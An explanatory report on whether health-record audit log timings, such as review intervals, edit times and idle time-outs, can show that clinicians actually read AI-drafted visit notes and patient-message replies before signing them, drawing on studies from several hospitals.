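# Review time and keystrokes in health-record audit logs as evidence that a clinician read an AI draft

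## Audit logs, AI drafts and what review time is meant to show

An electronic health record is the software in which a hospital or clinic keeps its patients' charts. Virtually every such system in the United States also keeps an audit log, which records to the second who opened which chart and whether they then viewed, edited or signed something. In the past few years, clinicians have begun using these systems to check and sign visit notes and replies to patients that were drafted by software.

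An audit log records roughly when an AI draft appeared on screen and when the clinician signed it. The time between the two is the review interval. A hospital might use this interval to find clinicians who sign without reading, and a lawyer might use it to argue that a particular doctor did so. Both would be using it as a proxy for whether the clinician read the draft and thought about whether it was right, which nobody observes and the log does not record.

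In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) write that the usual reassurance about AI drafts is that a clinician signs every note. They ran three commercial products on the same 142 consultations and found a verified failure in between 28% and 97% of the notes they sampled, depending on the standard they applied. Most of that range comes from differences in measurement, but even at the lowest figure, the clinician has something to catch in more than one note in four.

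### Two kinds of AI draft

Drafts of visit notes come from ambient scribes, software that listens to the consultation. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how the technology works, distinguishes them from older dictation systems, in which the clinician spoke the note aloud. This matters for review because a clinician who has dictated a sentence already knows what it should say, whereas one using an ambient scribe first sees the wording on the screen. According to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), 62.6% of the US hospitals that used Epic, the country's largest health-record vendor, belonged to health systems that had installed such a tool or were installing one by June 2025.

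*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes a pilot in which the clinician asks for the patient's consent and presses a record button in the health record's phone app. She stops the recording when the visit ends, and a draft is usually ready in under a minute. The next steps are clearest in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which compared drafts with the finished text at the University of California, Irvine. The software there writes section by section (history of the illness, physical exam, results, assessment and plan), and the clinician chooses which sections to insert into her note, corrects them and signs. In one example, a draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, which the clinician changed to 500 mg.

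The audit log records much less of this. *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity*, by Rule, Chiang and Hribar, includes a sample log in which a user edits a section of a note at 13:04:35, pends it (saves it unsigned) at 13:04:37 and signs it at 13:04:42. Each line gives the time, user, patient record, action and computer, but the log doesn't show what the edit changed. The recording and drafting happen in the scribe's software, and whether they appear in the health record's log depends on how the two systems connect.

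Replies to patients follow a shorter path. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied one at UC San Diego Health. When a patient wrote about a refill, a result, paperwork or a general question, the system generated a draft, on average 55 seconds after the message arrived. The physician selected the message, clicked "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply", edited the reply and sent it. The log recorded when the physician selected the message, clicked the button and sent the reply. Researchers time different parts of this path, so "read time" in that study and "read-to-action" time in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* may not cover the same interval.

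The San Diego system also added a line by default telling the patient that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. One of the raw drafts in the paper already ends with that line, before any physician had touched it, so the line is no evidence of review. That is partly why a time stamp is appealing. Most drafts do seem to need review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots clinicians used few of the drafts they were offered and nearly always had to edit the ones they used.

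### How a security record became research data

Audit logs exist to police access. Since 2005, the Security Rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has required healthcare organisations to record and examine activity in any system holding patient information, so that they can catch, for example, an employee looking up a neighbour's chart. Federal rules in 2014 added a technical standard for certified systems, so nearly all of them store at least the user, the patient record, the time and the action.

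Audit logs vary a lot above that minimum. Some record nearly every click and mouse movement (Adler-Milstein, Adelman and colleagues, *EHR audit logs*), but most keep only coarser events for a given screen or document, partly to save storage. Anyone building a measure of review first has to find out which kind of log they have.

Researchers began using audit logs because the alternative was to have an observer time clinicians by hand, and much of what they wanted to measure was workload. *Metrics for assessing physician activity using electronic health record log data* proposed seven core measures: total time in the record, work outside working hours, time on documentation, time on prescriptions, inbox time, teamwork on orders, and the undivided attention that patients get during a visit. All seven concern how efficiently a practice runs, so there is no reason to expect them to show whether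 clinicians read what they signed.

Audit logs can support claims about what a clinician was thinking, provided someone checks those claims. The best example in Adler-Milstein and colleagues' paper is a measure of orders placed for the wrong patient. It flags any order that a clinician places, cancels within ten minutes, and places again for a different patient within the next ten. That pattern is supposed to indicate that the clinician mistakenly thought she was in another chart. Researchers tested the measure by interviewing clinicians in real time after the log had flagged them, and it was right in 170 of 223 cases (76.2%). Users of the measure therefore know roughly how often it is wrong, and a measure of review needs the same kind of figure.

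Figures like that are scarce. Rule and colleagues' 2020 systematic review covered the medical literature up to July 2019 and found 85 articles that used audit logs to study clinical activity. Only 19 of them (22%) validated their results in any way, and only 9 (11%) did so by direct observation. The rest of the 19 relied on things like surveys, interviews or statements from the vendor. Fewer than half of the 85 articles gave any explanation of how the raw log was processed.

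Where researchers reported accuracy, it varied. Log-based estimates of the time a clinician spent in the record per patient visit ranged from 33% too low to 43% too high. Estimates of appointment length were more accurate, ranging from 14% too low to 29% too high. Longer activities are generally easier to time than short ones, which makes it hard to time the review of a draft, since a review can take only seconds.

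Research in this field has since grown faster than the validation of its measures. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, found another 102 articles from the following two and a half years, of which 8 reported validating a measure. Those eight tested such things as residents' duty hours and login times, but none tested whether a clinician had read something. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* calls direct observation the gold standard for this kind of work, but even an observer in the room can see only that a clinician is facing a screen.

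### Engagement and rubber-stamping

Engagement means reading the draft and checking it against what the reviewer knows or can look up. Rubber-stamping means approving it without doing either. A review can fall between the two, as when a clinician reads every word of a note but checks none of it.

Both terms describe mental work, but a bystander could see some signs of it. An engaged reviewer's eyes move down the text, and she scrolls if it runs past the bottom of the screen. If the draft mentions a dose she isn't sure of, she opens the medication list. She corrects what is wrong, and a minute later she can recall what was in the plan section. A rubber-stamper opens the draft and signs it, leaves a wrong dose uncorrected, and could not recall the plan. An audit log will usually record the opening of the medication list, the edit and the signature, and it may record the scrolling. It does not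 record the reviewer's eye movements or what she remembered.

Edits look like an easy way out, and they do help in one direction. A clinician who turns "one pump" into 500 mg has read that line, though perhaps not the next one. The absence of edits is much harder to interpret, since a careful reader and a careless one will both sign a correct draft unchanged. (Guo and colleagues sampled only notes with edits in them, so their counts can't show how many drafts go through untouched.)

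*KnowBench* (2026), a benchmark that rates clinical AI by the effort it saves, has the same problem. It reports that clinicians kept 97.99% of the drafted content, but acknowledges that a reader cannot tell how much of this was clinical substance and how much was template text that no one intended to edit. Some of the kept content was also carried forward from earlier visits, and clinicians do not always read such text before keeping it.

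### From an open draft to a caught error

People usually want to conclude from a review interval that the reviewer would have caught a mistake. Reaching that conclusion takes five steps, and any of them can fail.

1. The draft was open during the interval. It may have been open somewhere else before that. A clinician who goes through the draft in the scribe's own app and only then moves it into the chart has finished reading before the health record's clock starts. This is not far-fetched: O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, cite a comparison of scribes in which most products needed copying and pasting.
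2. Someone was looking at it. A three-minute gap between two logged actions could be three minutes of reading or a walk down the corridor, as Rule and colleagues pointed out in 2022. Idle time-outs, which stop the clock after some seconds without input, remove the walk but can remove silent reading along with it.
3. That person read the text. In the San Diego inbox the patient's message and the draft reply appeared together, so a physician could spend the whole interval on the message and barely glance at the draft.
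4. She checked the content. AI drafts read fluently whether or not they are right. If the epilepsy note had said 250 mg in place of 500, the sentence would have looked perfectly normal, and only a reader who remembered the dose or looked it up would have stopped at it.
5. She would have caught an error. Omissions are the obvious problem, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there, and O'Kane and colleagues suggest that they may be particularly hard to spot for this reason. A clinician can compare every sentence on the page with her memory of the visit and never think of the allergy that the draft left out. Whether more time spent on review leads to more errors caught is something only an experiment can settle.

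The audit log is direct evidence of whether the reviewer opened the draft, but only weak evidence about the next two steps. It gives at best indirect evidence that the reviewer checked the draft, such as a record of a lab result they opened during the review.

### What a short interval can rule out

The review interval can serve as evidence only because reading takes time. If a draft has W words and v is the fastest speed, in words per minute, at which anyone could really read it, a full reading takes at least W/v minutes. This minimum is the draft's reading floor. If the interval is shorter than the floor, the reviewer did not read the whole draft within it. A longer interval shows only that she had enough time to do so.

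The sample log in the 2020 review illustrates both points. Seven seconds pass between the user's edit and her signature. If the note had 300 words, she would have had to read more than 2,500 words a minute to finish it in that time, which is too fast for ordinary reading. Further down, the same user views a patient summary at 13:05:32 and again at 13:13:32, with nothing logged in between. She could equally have spent those eight minutes studying the summary or seeing a patient.

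The short interval is the stronger evidence of the two, but it supports less than people tend to infer from it. It can show that the reviewer did not read the whole draft in those seven seconds, but not that she approved it unread. The sample log starts with the edit, so she could have spent ten minutes on the note before the first line shown. She could also have read only the plan. And some drafts are a single sentence about a refill, which can be read in a few seconds. The inference therefore requires the total time the reviewer spent on the draft, the draft's word count, and a defensible maximum reading speed. Whether real logs can supply these needs to be tested.

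### One document, one reviewer, one organisation

People put three different questions to the same column of review times.

In a complaint or lawsuit, the question is whether a particular clinician read a particular note. The evidence is a single interval, which is subject to timing error, and the answer may depend on details such as whether she had already seen the text on her phone. Group figures help little. In the San Diego study, among the physicians who got drafts first, the middle half of read times in the opening three weeks ran from 15 to 70 seconds. A physician who took 14 seconds was therefore not unusual, but that doesn't establish whether she read the message.

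A manager is more likely to ask whether a clinician reads drafts as a rule. The manager can then use hundreds of intervals, so a phone call during one review hardly matters, but the clinician's habits and mix of work matter more. A doctor who always reads drafts in the scribe's app and signs them in the health record will seem to approve every draft without reading it. A doctor whose inbox is mostly refills will look hasty next to a colleague who answers long questions about test results.

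Whether review works across an organisation depends on how many errors the drafts contain and how many get past the person signing. Clinicians in one department could read every draft and still miss most of the omissions. Another department could have several very fast signers with little resulting harm, if its drafts were short and mostly right. The answer also depends on which documents are counted. *KnowBench* bases its score on finalized documents and does not report what share of the drafts delivered to the health record clinicians went on to sign. A clinician who reads a bad draft closely and discards it has done what review is for, but a dataset of signed notes will exclude that review.

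## Choosing when the clock starts and stops

Measuring a review interval requires one logged event to start the clock and another to stop it. No pair is standard, and studies of AI drafts have used at least six. Their typical times range from about half a minute to 19 minutes. Some of that spread reflects differences in the work, since a reply about a refill takes much less effort than an emergency department note, but a lot of it comes from the choice of events. Most of the researchers chose events to measure whether AI drafts save time, and several of those choices are poor tests of whether anyone read the draft.

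### Replies to patients

The San Diego pilot took place in 2023 with an early version of the drafting tool, so its times are outdated, but later researchers have used much the same definitions. Tai-Seale and colleagues measured read time and reply time separately. Read time ran from when the physician most recently selected the message to when she clicked "reply", "start with draft" or "start blank reply". Reply time ran from that click until she sent the reply. They analysed 10,679 replies from 122 physicians, of whom 25 got drafts immediately, 27 got them three weeks later and 70 never got them.

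Read time rose by an estimated 21.8% once physicians had drafts (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Reply time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be chance. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that read time rose because physicians had both the patient's message and the draft to read, and perhaps because they were looking for invented content. That is plausible, but in the group that got drafts first, the median rose only from 26 seconds to 31. One draft printed in the paper has 103 words, too many to read in five seconds. Perhaps most physicians skimmed, or some read the drafts properly while others ignored them. They may also have done much of their reading after the click, once the draft was open in the reply box.

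*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* offers some evidence for this last possibility. It covers 919 messages answered by 100 clinicians at the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, in 2024. Its read-to-action time runs from the last view of the message to the start of the reply, which is nearly the same interval as San Diego's read time. The Groningen researchers also reported which button the clinician had clicked, which Tai-Seale and colleagues did not.

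Clinicians who started with the draft and kept at least a tenth of its wording took a median of 53 seconds to click, compared with 34 for those who started with a blank reply. Both groups had a draft on the screen, so the 19-second gap reflects a comparison between people who wanted the draft and people who didn't, and is not a reliable measure of reading time. A doctor who already knows what she wants to say may click "start blank reply" almost at once. After the click, clinicians who used the draft spent less time drafting (74 seconds) than those who started blank (88 seconds). The total time from last view to sending was about the same (153 and 157 seconds).

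Among replies that made real use of the draft, the median draft length was 34 words in the shortest group, 53 in the middle group and 100 in the longest. Clinicians took 56, 53 and 55 seconds before clicking "start with draft", and 43, 74 and 145 seconds after. If they had been reading the drafts in full before clicking, the time before the click should have increased with draft length. It looks more as if they glanced at the draft, clicked, and then read it while editing. This isn't conclusive, because a longer reply also takes longer to edit, and the patients' messages may have differed. Still, a clock that stops at "start with draft" may miss most of the review.

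Even when studies time the same events, they can report different results because they summarise the times differently. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, timed replies at Stanford in the summer of 2023 using almost the same definitions as the San Diego study. Mean read time was 113 seconds before the drafts were introduced and 118 after, which was not a significant change. These figures are about four times San Diego's. The Stanford group included nurses, who took longer, but primary care physicians and other prescribing clinicians still averaged 93 seconds before the pilot. Most of the gap probably comes from Stanford's use of means, since a few messages left open for half an hour will raise a mean but barely change a median. Garcia and colleagues discarded read times above 3,000 seconds (50 minutes), while the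 Groningen cut-off was ten minutes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes the measured time savings from AI-drafted replies as inconsistent, and differences like these may be part of the reason.

Unlike the other two groups, Garcia and colleagues also timed views that ended in an action other than a reply. These views averaged 33 seconds during the pilot. They matter for review because a clinician may read a draft, decide it is not useful, and handle the message another way.

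In all three hospitals, the clock started when the clinician last opened the message. Suppose a doctor reads a message and its draft at lunchtime, phones the pharmacy, and reopens the message at four o'clock to send the reply. Her recorded read time could be two seconds. This hardly matters in a study of average workload, but it is a serious fault in a list of suspiciously fast reviews, because she would appear on the list even though she did what she should.

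The New York figures are harder to compare with the others. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 health professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. It found that using a draft cut turnaround time by 6.76%, although it took slightly more actions in the inbox. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives the medians as 331 seconds with the draft and 355 from scratch. Neither the abstract nor the university's account defines which events start and end "turnaround". Since 331 seconds is more than twice Groningen's total from last view to sending, the New York clock may start earlier, or the staff there may take longer.

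In Mandal and colleagues' study, clinicians chose "start with draft" in only 19.4% of cases, and 80% of the messages got no response, though each had a draft. In a passage in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, the researchers say it is hard to be certain whether anyone read the unused drafts. They estimate that reading the patient's message and the draft takes about 135% longer than reading the message alone. On that estimate, a physician who needs 25 seconds for a message would need 59 seconds for both. San Diego's median with drafts was about 31 seconds. The two hospitals' messages may differ, and San Diego's figure includes physicians who ignored the draft, but the comparison again suggests that few drafts were read in full before the click.

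### Visit notes

Researchers studying visit notes have mostly timed editing. The review *For the record* reports that even this measure is uncommon. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Some figures from real clinics are higher and others are lower.

Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, studied 1,295 clinicians at Capio, a large healthcare provider in Sweden, between April 2024 and October 2025. They measured the time from a clinician's first edit to the draft to the last, whether the clinician typed, dictated or told the software what to change. This included idle time, but they excluded notes that took more than three hours. The median was 93 seconds and the mean was 226 seconds.

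This clock leaves out the time before the first edit and after the last. A clinician who reads a draft for four minutes, takes three seconds to correct a dose, and then spends another minute checking the plan has an editing time of three seconds. The clock also covers only the scribe's own app, so it leaves out later changes made in the health record. Editing time also varies for reasons that have little to do with how careful the clinician is. Editing on a phone took about twice as long as on a desktop computer, which Sanmark and colleagues attribute largely to touch keyboards and small screens. Notes from telephone visits took 55% less time to edit than notes from in-person visits.

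*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) used a longer interval in its study of 14 emergency departments run by Inova, a Virginia health system, from May 2024 to June 2025. The clock started when the clinician first pressed a key or placed the cursor in the note after the initial draft, and it stopped when she signed the note. The measured time excluded stretches of more than 60 seconds without input. Among 164 clinicians who wrote some notes with the scribe and some without, the median time was 19.2 minutes for AI notes and 18.4 for conventional ones. The difference was not significant when each clinician's AI notes were compared with her own conventional notes.

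Inova's median for AI notes is 12 times Capio's, but the gap isn't a measure of how much more carefully Inova's doctors reviewed their drafts. Inova's clock ran until the note was signed and covered work on the whole note, while the scribe's output was matched to only three parts of the template (the history, the physical exam, and the assessment and plan). Editing time therefore probably includes work on other sections, such as the one explaining the medical decisions. The clock also starts only when a clinician clicks into the text, so it leaves out any reading done before the click.

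A third clock comes from *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026), which followed 27 junior doctors through 15,615 discharge letters at the university eye clinic in Freiburg, Germany. The software offered short suggestions in grey as the doctor typed the letter's conclusion, rather than a full draft, and she could accept them with a keystroke or keep typing. The clock started when she clicked into the text editor and stopped at her last keystroke before leaving it. Writing speed rose from 39.5 to 46.7 words per minute among doctors who chose to use the suggestions, and from 41.8 to 44.4 among those who did not. These speeds provide little evidence about review.

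The Freiburg clock would also be a bad choice for timing the review of full drafts. A careful reviewer often rereads the text after her last correction, which this clock does not count. It also stops when she moves to another part of the health record, so it leaves out the time she spends looking up a lab result to check a sentence. In Freiburg, the senior physicians reviewed the complete letters and had to approve every one. Heilmeyer and colleagues counted the rounds of review each letter needed (an average of 1.36 before the doctors started using the software and 1.26 after) but did not time them.

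### Drafts that nobody edits

A clock that starts at the first edit records no time for drafts that nobody edits. Capio's software generated 376,596 notes during the study, and Sanmark and colleagues left 138,196 of them out of the headline median because they had no recorded edits. Those counts put the unedited share at 37%, but the paper's text gives it as approximately 42% of all generated notes. The 42% may rest on a different set of notes, since it is close to the shares reported for clinicians' first two months with the scribe (42.4%) and for the time after that (41.2%).

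Sanmark and colleagues could not establish what happened to these notes. Based on conversations with users, they describe three possibilities. Clinicians may have moved the draft into the health record unchanged, moved it and then edited it there, where the scribe's clock could not time the edits, or abandoned it and written the note from scratch. The first group would include both rubber-stamped notes and notes that a clinician read closely and found to be correct. The second group might include some of the most thorough reviews in the dataset.

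The researchers specified the exclusion in advance and had good reasons for it. They wanted to know how much work the scribe left for clinicians, and counting abandoned drafts as zero seconds would have understated that work. When they counted unedited notes as zero in a separate analysis, the median fell to about 20 seconds. Leaving those notes out is cautious for a study of efficiency but not for a study of review, because it removes the drafts that clinicians are most likely to have approved unread and bases the median only on notes that someone edited.

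Kashiouris and colleagues lost the same kind of note through a different rule. They treated an editing time of zero seconds as implausible if the note contained text, and excluded it along with errors such as negative times. This makes sense for a conventional note, since a doctor who has just typed or dictated something will usually edit it again before signing. With an AI draft, zero is possible because the clinician can open the note and sign it without clicking in it. The rule therefore removes mostly errors from conventional notes but may remove real approvals of AI drafts.

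The share of drafts that clinicians leave unedited will vary from place to place. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians in one medical group rated 494 of their own AI notes and reported that 104 (21.1%) needed no editing before they went into the record. That share is smaller than Capio's, but it is self-reported and concerns notes that the clinicians submitted. Even at 21%, a measure that drops unedited drafts would miss about one in five signed notes.

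Notes with full retention and no editing time are the ones a test for rubber-stamping needs most. *KnowBench*, which comes from a company that sells a scribe, describes the combination of high retention and near-zero review time as the direct detector of rubber-stamp review. "Direct" is too strong, since a short, correct note can produce the same combination. But the detector can't work if the researcher has already deleted all of these notes.

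As a safeguard, Capio's software prevents clinicians from transferring a note to the health record until a mandatory review period has passed. This ensures that the draft was available for a minimum time, though the clinician may have spent that time doing something else. It would also make the interval from opening to transfer harder to interpret, because a fast reader and someone who reads nothing might both transfer the note as soon as the wait ends and so have identical intervals.

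### One reply timed in every way

An invented example shows how much these clocks can differ. A physician selects a patient's message at 0 seconds and reads it. At 20 seconds she starts reading the draft beside it, and at 50 seconds she clicks "start with draft". She makes one edit, from 70 to 74 seconds, and sends the reply at 90. The second version is the same except that she makes no edit. In the third, she reads the patient's message, clicks "start with draft" at 20 seconds and sends the reply at 22 without looking at the draft.

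We can apply the clocks designed for notes if we assume that sending counts as signing, that "start with draft" opens the editor, and that the clinician first puts the cursor in the text when she makes her edit.

| Clock | Read, one edit | Read, no edit | Not read, no edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, Stanford and Groningen: last view to reply click | 50 s | 50 s | 20 s |
| San Diego, Stanford and Groningen: reply click to sending | 40 s | 40 s | 2 s |
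| Stanford and Groningen: last view to sending | 90 s | 90 s | 22 s |
| Capio: first edit to last edit | 4 s | excluded | excluded |
| Inova: first keystroke or cursor placement to signature | 20 s | 0 s, excluded | 0 s, excluded |
| Freiburg: click into editor to last keystroke | 24 s | no keystroke to stop the clock | no keystroke to stop the clock |

New York's turnaround time has no row, because its two events would be guesswork.

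The physician in the first version spent at least 30 seconds reading the draft, but none of the clocks measures 30 seconds. The first measures 50 because it includes time spent on the patient's message, and Capio's measures 4 because it times only the correction. Small software details can also change the result. If "start with draft" automatically placed the cursor in the text, Inova's clock would start at the 50-second mark and measure 40 seconds whether or not the physician edited the draft.

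The last two columns matter more for rubber-stamping. The physician read the whole draft in one and none of it in the other, yet the three clocks that depend on editing record no time for either reply. The clocks for messages do distinguish the two, with a whole interval of 90 seconds when she read the draft and 22 when she didn't. But a physician who took a phone call at 20 seconds, clicked at 50 and sent the reply at 90 without looking at the draft would have the same times as the careful reader.

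For this purpose, an interval that is too long is a smaller problem than one that is too short, because a claim that nobody read the draft needs an upper limit on the reading time. The time from first view to sending comes closest to providing one, as long as it includes every time the clinician had the draft open. Capio's 4 seconds could not support such a claim, because the clock was off while she was reading. San Diego's read time is in between, since it includes reading before the click but not after it. Judging by the Groningen figures, most of the reading may happen after the click.

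### Events to log and figures to report

Few existing logs contain everything this requires. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that ordinary audit logs do not record the use of AI models. They propose a standard, MedLog, that gives each run of a model its own identifier. Later events can be linked to that identifier, including what the clinician does in the health record after seeing the output. They have tried MedLog in four places, on tasks such as predicting deterioration in intensive care, though not on a scribe. For a scribe's drafts, the shared identifier would remove the need to guess which draft became which note.

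A log built to measure review should record the following events, each with its time, the user and the draft's identifier:

1. The software finishes the draft (keep the full text and the word count).
2. The draft appears on a user's screen or leaves it, every time, in the scribe's app as well as in the health record.
3. The user clicks to start a reply, or inserts the draft into a note.
4. The user places the cursor in the text or makes an edit (log each edit, since the first and last alone hide what happened between them).
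5. The user opens another part of the chart while the draft is waiting.
6. The draft moves from the scribe to the health record.
7. The user signs, sends or discards the draft, or leaves it unused (keep the final text).

Keeping both the AI draft and the final note is feasible. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, researchers at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne collected the transcript of each consultation, the uncorrected AI note and the corrected note from the patient's record. Comparing the two notes shows whether the clinician changed the draft, even if she edited it outside the scribe.

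The main measure should be the total time the draft was on the signing clinician's screen, across all views, before she signed. This dwell time includes interruptions, so a separate figure should exclude idle time. The time from first edit to last is also worth reporting, labeled as a measure of editing work.

When a clinician replies to a patient, the message and the draft appear side by side, so no choice of logged events can separate the time spent on each. A hospital could get a clear starting point by hiding the draft until the clinician asks to see it. In the invented example, the clock would then start at 20 seconds, when the physician turned to the draft. But this would add a click to every message, and some clinicians would probably stop looking at drafts.

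The report should also account for every draft, including those with no usable time. *KnowBench* sensibly recommends stating what share of the generated drafts clinicians were shown and what share of those they signed, though its own first release follows this rule only in part. For review, the report should also split the signed drafts into edited and unedited, and give a separate distribution of times for each. An unedited draft with a known viewing time should stay in the data. If the viewing time is missing, the report should count the draft as missing rather than enter its time as zero. The report should also state any upper cut-off and how many drafts it removed, and give the median and quartiles, since a mean alone can hide a large group of very short reviews.

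At Capio, such a report would begin with the 376,596 generated notes and divide the 138,196 unedited ones into those that clinicians transferred to the health record and those that they did not. The software already tracks transfers so that site managers can monitor them, and Sanmark and colleagues write that linking those records to the editing times would be technically possible. They did not have the transfer records for this study because nobody had included them in the extract.

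## Removing idle time and checking the log against observation

Researchers and vendors try to remove interruptions from dwell time by subtracting gaps between inputs, and they call what remains active time. For a clinician who reads without touching the mouse, active time is often further from reading time than dwell time is.

The calculation needs the time of each input (t₀, t₁ and so on) and an idle time-out, T. A gap shorter than T counts in full. Some analysts cap longer gaps at T, so active time is the sum of min(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ, T) over all the gaps. Others drop longer gaps. Sinha, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU*, capped gaps at one minute. If a doctor opened a lab result at 10:00 and a note at 10:07, the lab result got one minute and the other six counted as idle. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient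 medicine residents* dropped gaps longer than five minutes.

Neither method can distinguish silent reading from absence. If one clinician reads a one-screen draft for 30 seconds before signing it, and another spends 30 seconds answering a colleague's question before signing, their records are identical. The measured review time for both is 30 seconds with a long time-out and almost zero with a short one.

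### The rules in use

Rule and colleagues found that only 34 of the 58 articles in the 2022 review that measured active time explained how they did so, counting those that only cited another paper. Every study that used a vendor's measure and gave its rule used either Epic's or Cerner's. Epic stops counting after 5 seconds without a click or keystroke. Cerner, now Oracle Health, counts time as active if actions are less than 45 seconds apart, or if the user makes more than 15 keystrokes, 3 clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement in a minute.

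Epic still appears to use a 5-second time-out, as Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues describe in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (July 2026). Oracle's rule is harder to check. Munson Healthcare's *Cerner Oracle Health Analytics Guide* (2024) tells practice managers that time in the record includes only active use, which fits the older description but doesn't confirm the thresholds.

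Researchers who work from the raw log have used time-outs of 30, 45, 60 or 90 seconds, or 5 minutes. Inova's 60-second limit falls within this range. A few researchers instead count every one-minute or five-minute block that contains any activity. The Capio study had no idle rule, only its three-hour cut-off.

The vendors' rules have a known weakness in measuring silent reading. In an EHRIntelligence article, researchers comparing Epic's method with Cerner's say that both "likely undercount activities such as note reading" and that neither has a public validation. Rule and colleagues found a reference to a validation in which Cerner compared its measures with direct observation of 337 clinicians in five health systems, but the results were unpublished when they wrote.

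A time-out is also hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the log contains. In *Creating Conversion Factors from EHR Event Log Data*, Magon, Helkey and colleagues (2023) looked for the time-out that would make totals from the raw log match those in Signal, Epic's dashboard of vendor measures. They compared 53.7 million logged events from 242 primary care physicians with 6,850 Signal figures. The closest matches ranged from 90 seconds, for work in the screens used during a visit, to 360 seconds, for after-hours work, even though Signal stops counting after 5 seconds of inactivity.

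The likely reason is that the two calculations start from different data. Baxter, Apathy and colleagues report in *Measures of electronic health record use in outpatient settings across vendors* that vendors often use logs more detailed than the audit log that federal rules require. A doctor who types steadily for two minutes produces hundreds of keystrokes, with no pause as long as 5 seconds, but perhaps only two lines in the audit log. Applying a 5-second time-out to those two lines would discard nearly all of her typing time.

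Conversion factors let a hospital compare its figures with published ones. They can't show that either set is right, because Magon and colleagues compared the measures with each other and not with what clinicians were doing. They also used monthly figures, so a factor that works for a physician's monthly figure may be badly wrong for a single draft.

### Forty seconds with a draft

Suppose a clinician reads a draft for 40 seconds. She scrolls at 0, 15 and 30 seconds and signs at 40, leaving gaps of 15, 15 and 10 seconds. A 5-second time-out with capping counts only 5 seconds of each gap, for a total of 15, while a 60-second time-out counts all 40.

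The table adds two more reviews. In the first, the draft fits on the screen and she reads it for the same 40 seconds without scrolling. In the second, she opens the draft, leaves at once, comes back after four minutes and signs it without reading it. Opening and signing count as inputs in all three reviews.

| Rule | Reads, scrolling | Reads, no scrolling | Away for four minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
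| 5 s, long gaps capped | 15 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| 5 s, long gaps dropped | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| 45 s, long gaps dropped (the gap test in Cerner's rule) | 40 s | 40 s | 0 s |
| 60 s, long gaps capped | 40 s | 40 s | 60 s |
| 60 s, long gaps dropped | 40 s | 40 s | 0 s |
| 5 min, long gaps dropped | 40 s | 40 s | 240 s |
| No time-out | 40 s | 40 s | 240 s |

With a 5-second time-out, the clinician who read the whole draft without scrolling gets the same credit as the one who was absent and read none of it. With a 60-second time-out that caps longer gaps instead of dropping them, the absent clinician gets more credit than the one who read the draft. Published descriptions of Epic's rule don't specify whether it caps long gaps or drops them. They also mention clicks and keystrokes but not scrolling. If the scroll wheel doesn't count as an input, a clinician who scrolls while reading gets no more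 credit than one who reads without scrolling.

Dropping gaps of more than 60 seconds does well in this table only because of the numbers chosen. A clinician reading at 240 words a minute takes 75 seconds to read a 300-word screen, and if she didn't move the mouse, none of that time would count as review time. If she instead spent 50 seconds looking at her phone, all of it would count.

A short time-out distorts measured review time most for short drafts, because the reader has no reason to scroll. The 103-word reply printed in the San Diego paper would take about 26 seconds to read at the same speed. If the log capped that gap at 5 seconds, the calculated reading speed would be more than 1,200 words a minute, which would appear to prove that a clinician who read the draft at an ordinary speed had not read it.

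A claim that nobody read a draft should therefore be based on dwell time. Active time is more useful when the interval is long. If a draft was open for 20 minutes, active time gives some idea of how much of that time anyone was at the computer. The time-out for this purpose should be longer than a slow reader needs to read a full screen.

### Comparisons with screen recordings and observers

The comparison that best supports log-based timing comes from a 36-bed paediatric intensive care unit at Stanford. Sinha and colleagues obtained screen recordings of 31 clinicians over 91 clinician-days in summer 2020. One researcher noted when each clinician logged in, stopped working and logged out, and a second independently checked a fifth of the recordings.

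Total time between login and logout in the log closely matched the recordings (correlation r = 0.98). The median was 61 minutes a day in the log and 63 in the recordings, so the log can be used to measure how long these clinicians were logged in.

Active time agreed much less closely with the recordings. The correlation was 0.72 with the one-minute time-out, and the median was 10 minutes a day in the log against 47 in the recordings. The lower quartile was zero in the log and 18.5 minutes in the recordings, so the log showed no active time on at least a quarter of the days. Each logged minute corresponded to 1.9 observed minutes on average, but multiplying by 1.9 would raise the logged median only to 19 minutes.

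Part of that gap comes from how Sinha and colleagues scored the recordings. They counted a clinician as inactive only if a pause lasted until the computer locked itself, which took 5 to 15 minutes, so someone who left for three minutes and came back counted as active throughout. The true figure for active time probably lies between the two medians. A screen recording cannot show where, because a motionless screen looks the same whether or not someone is reading it.

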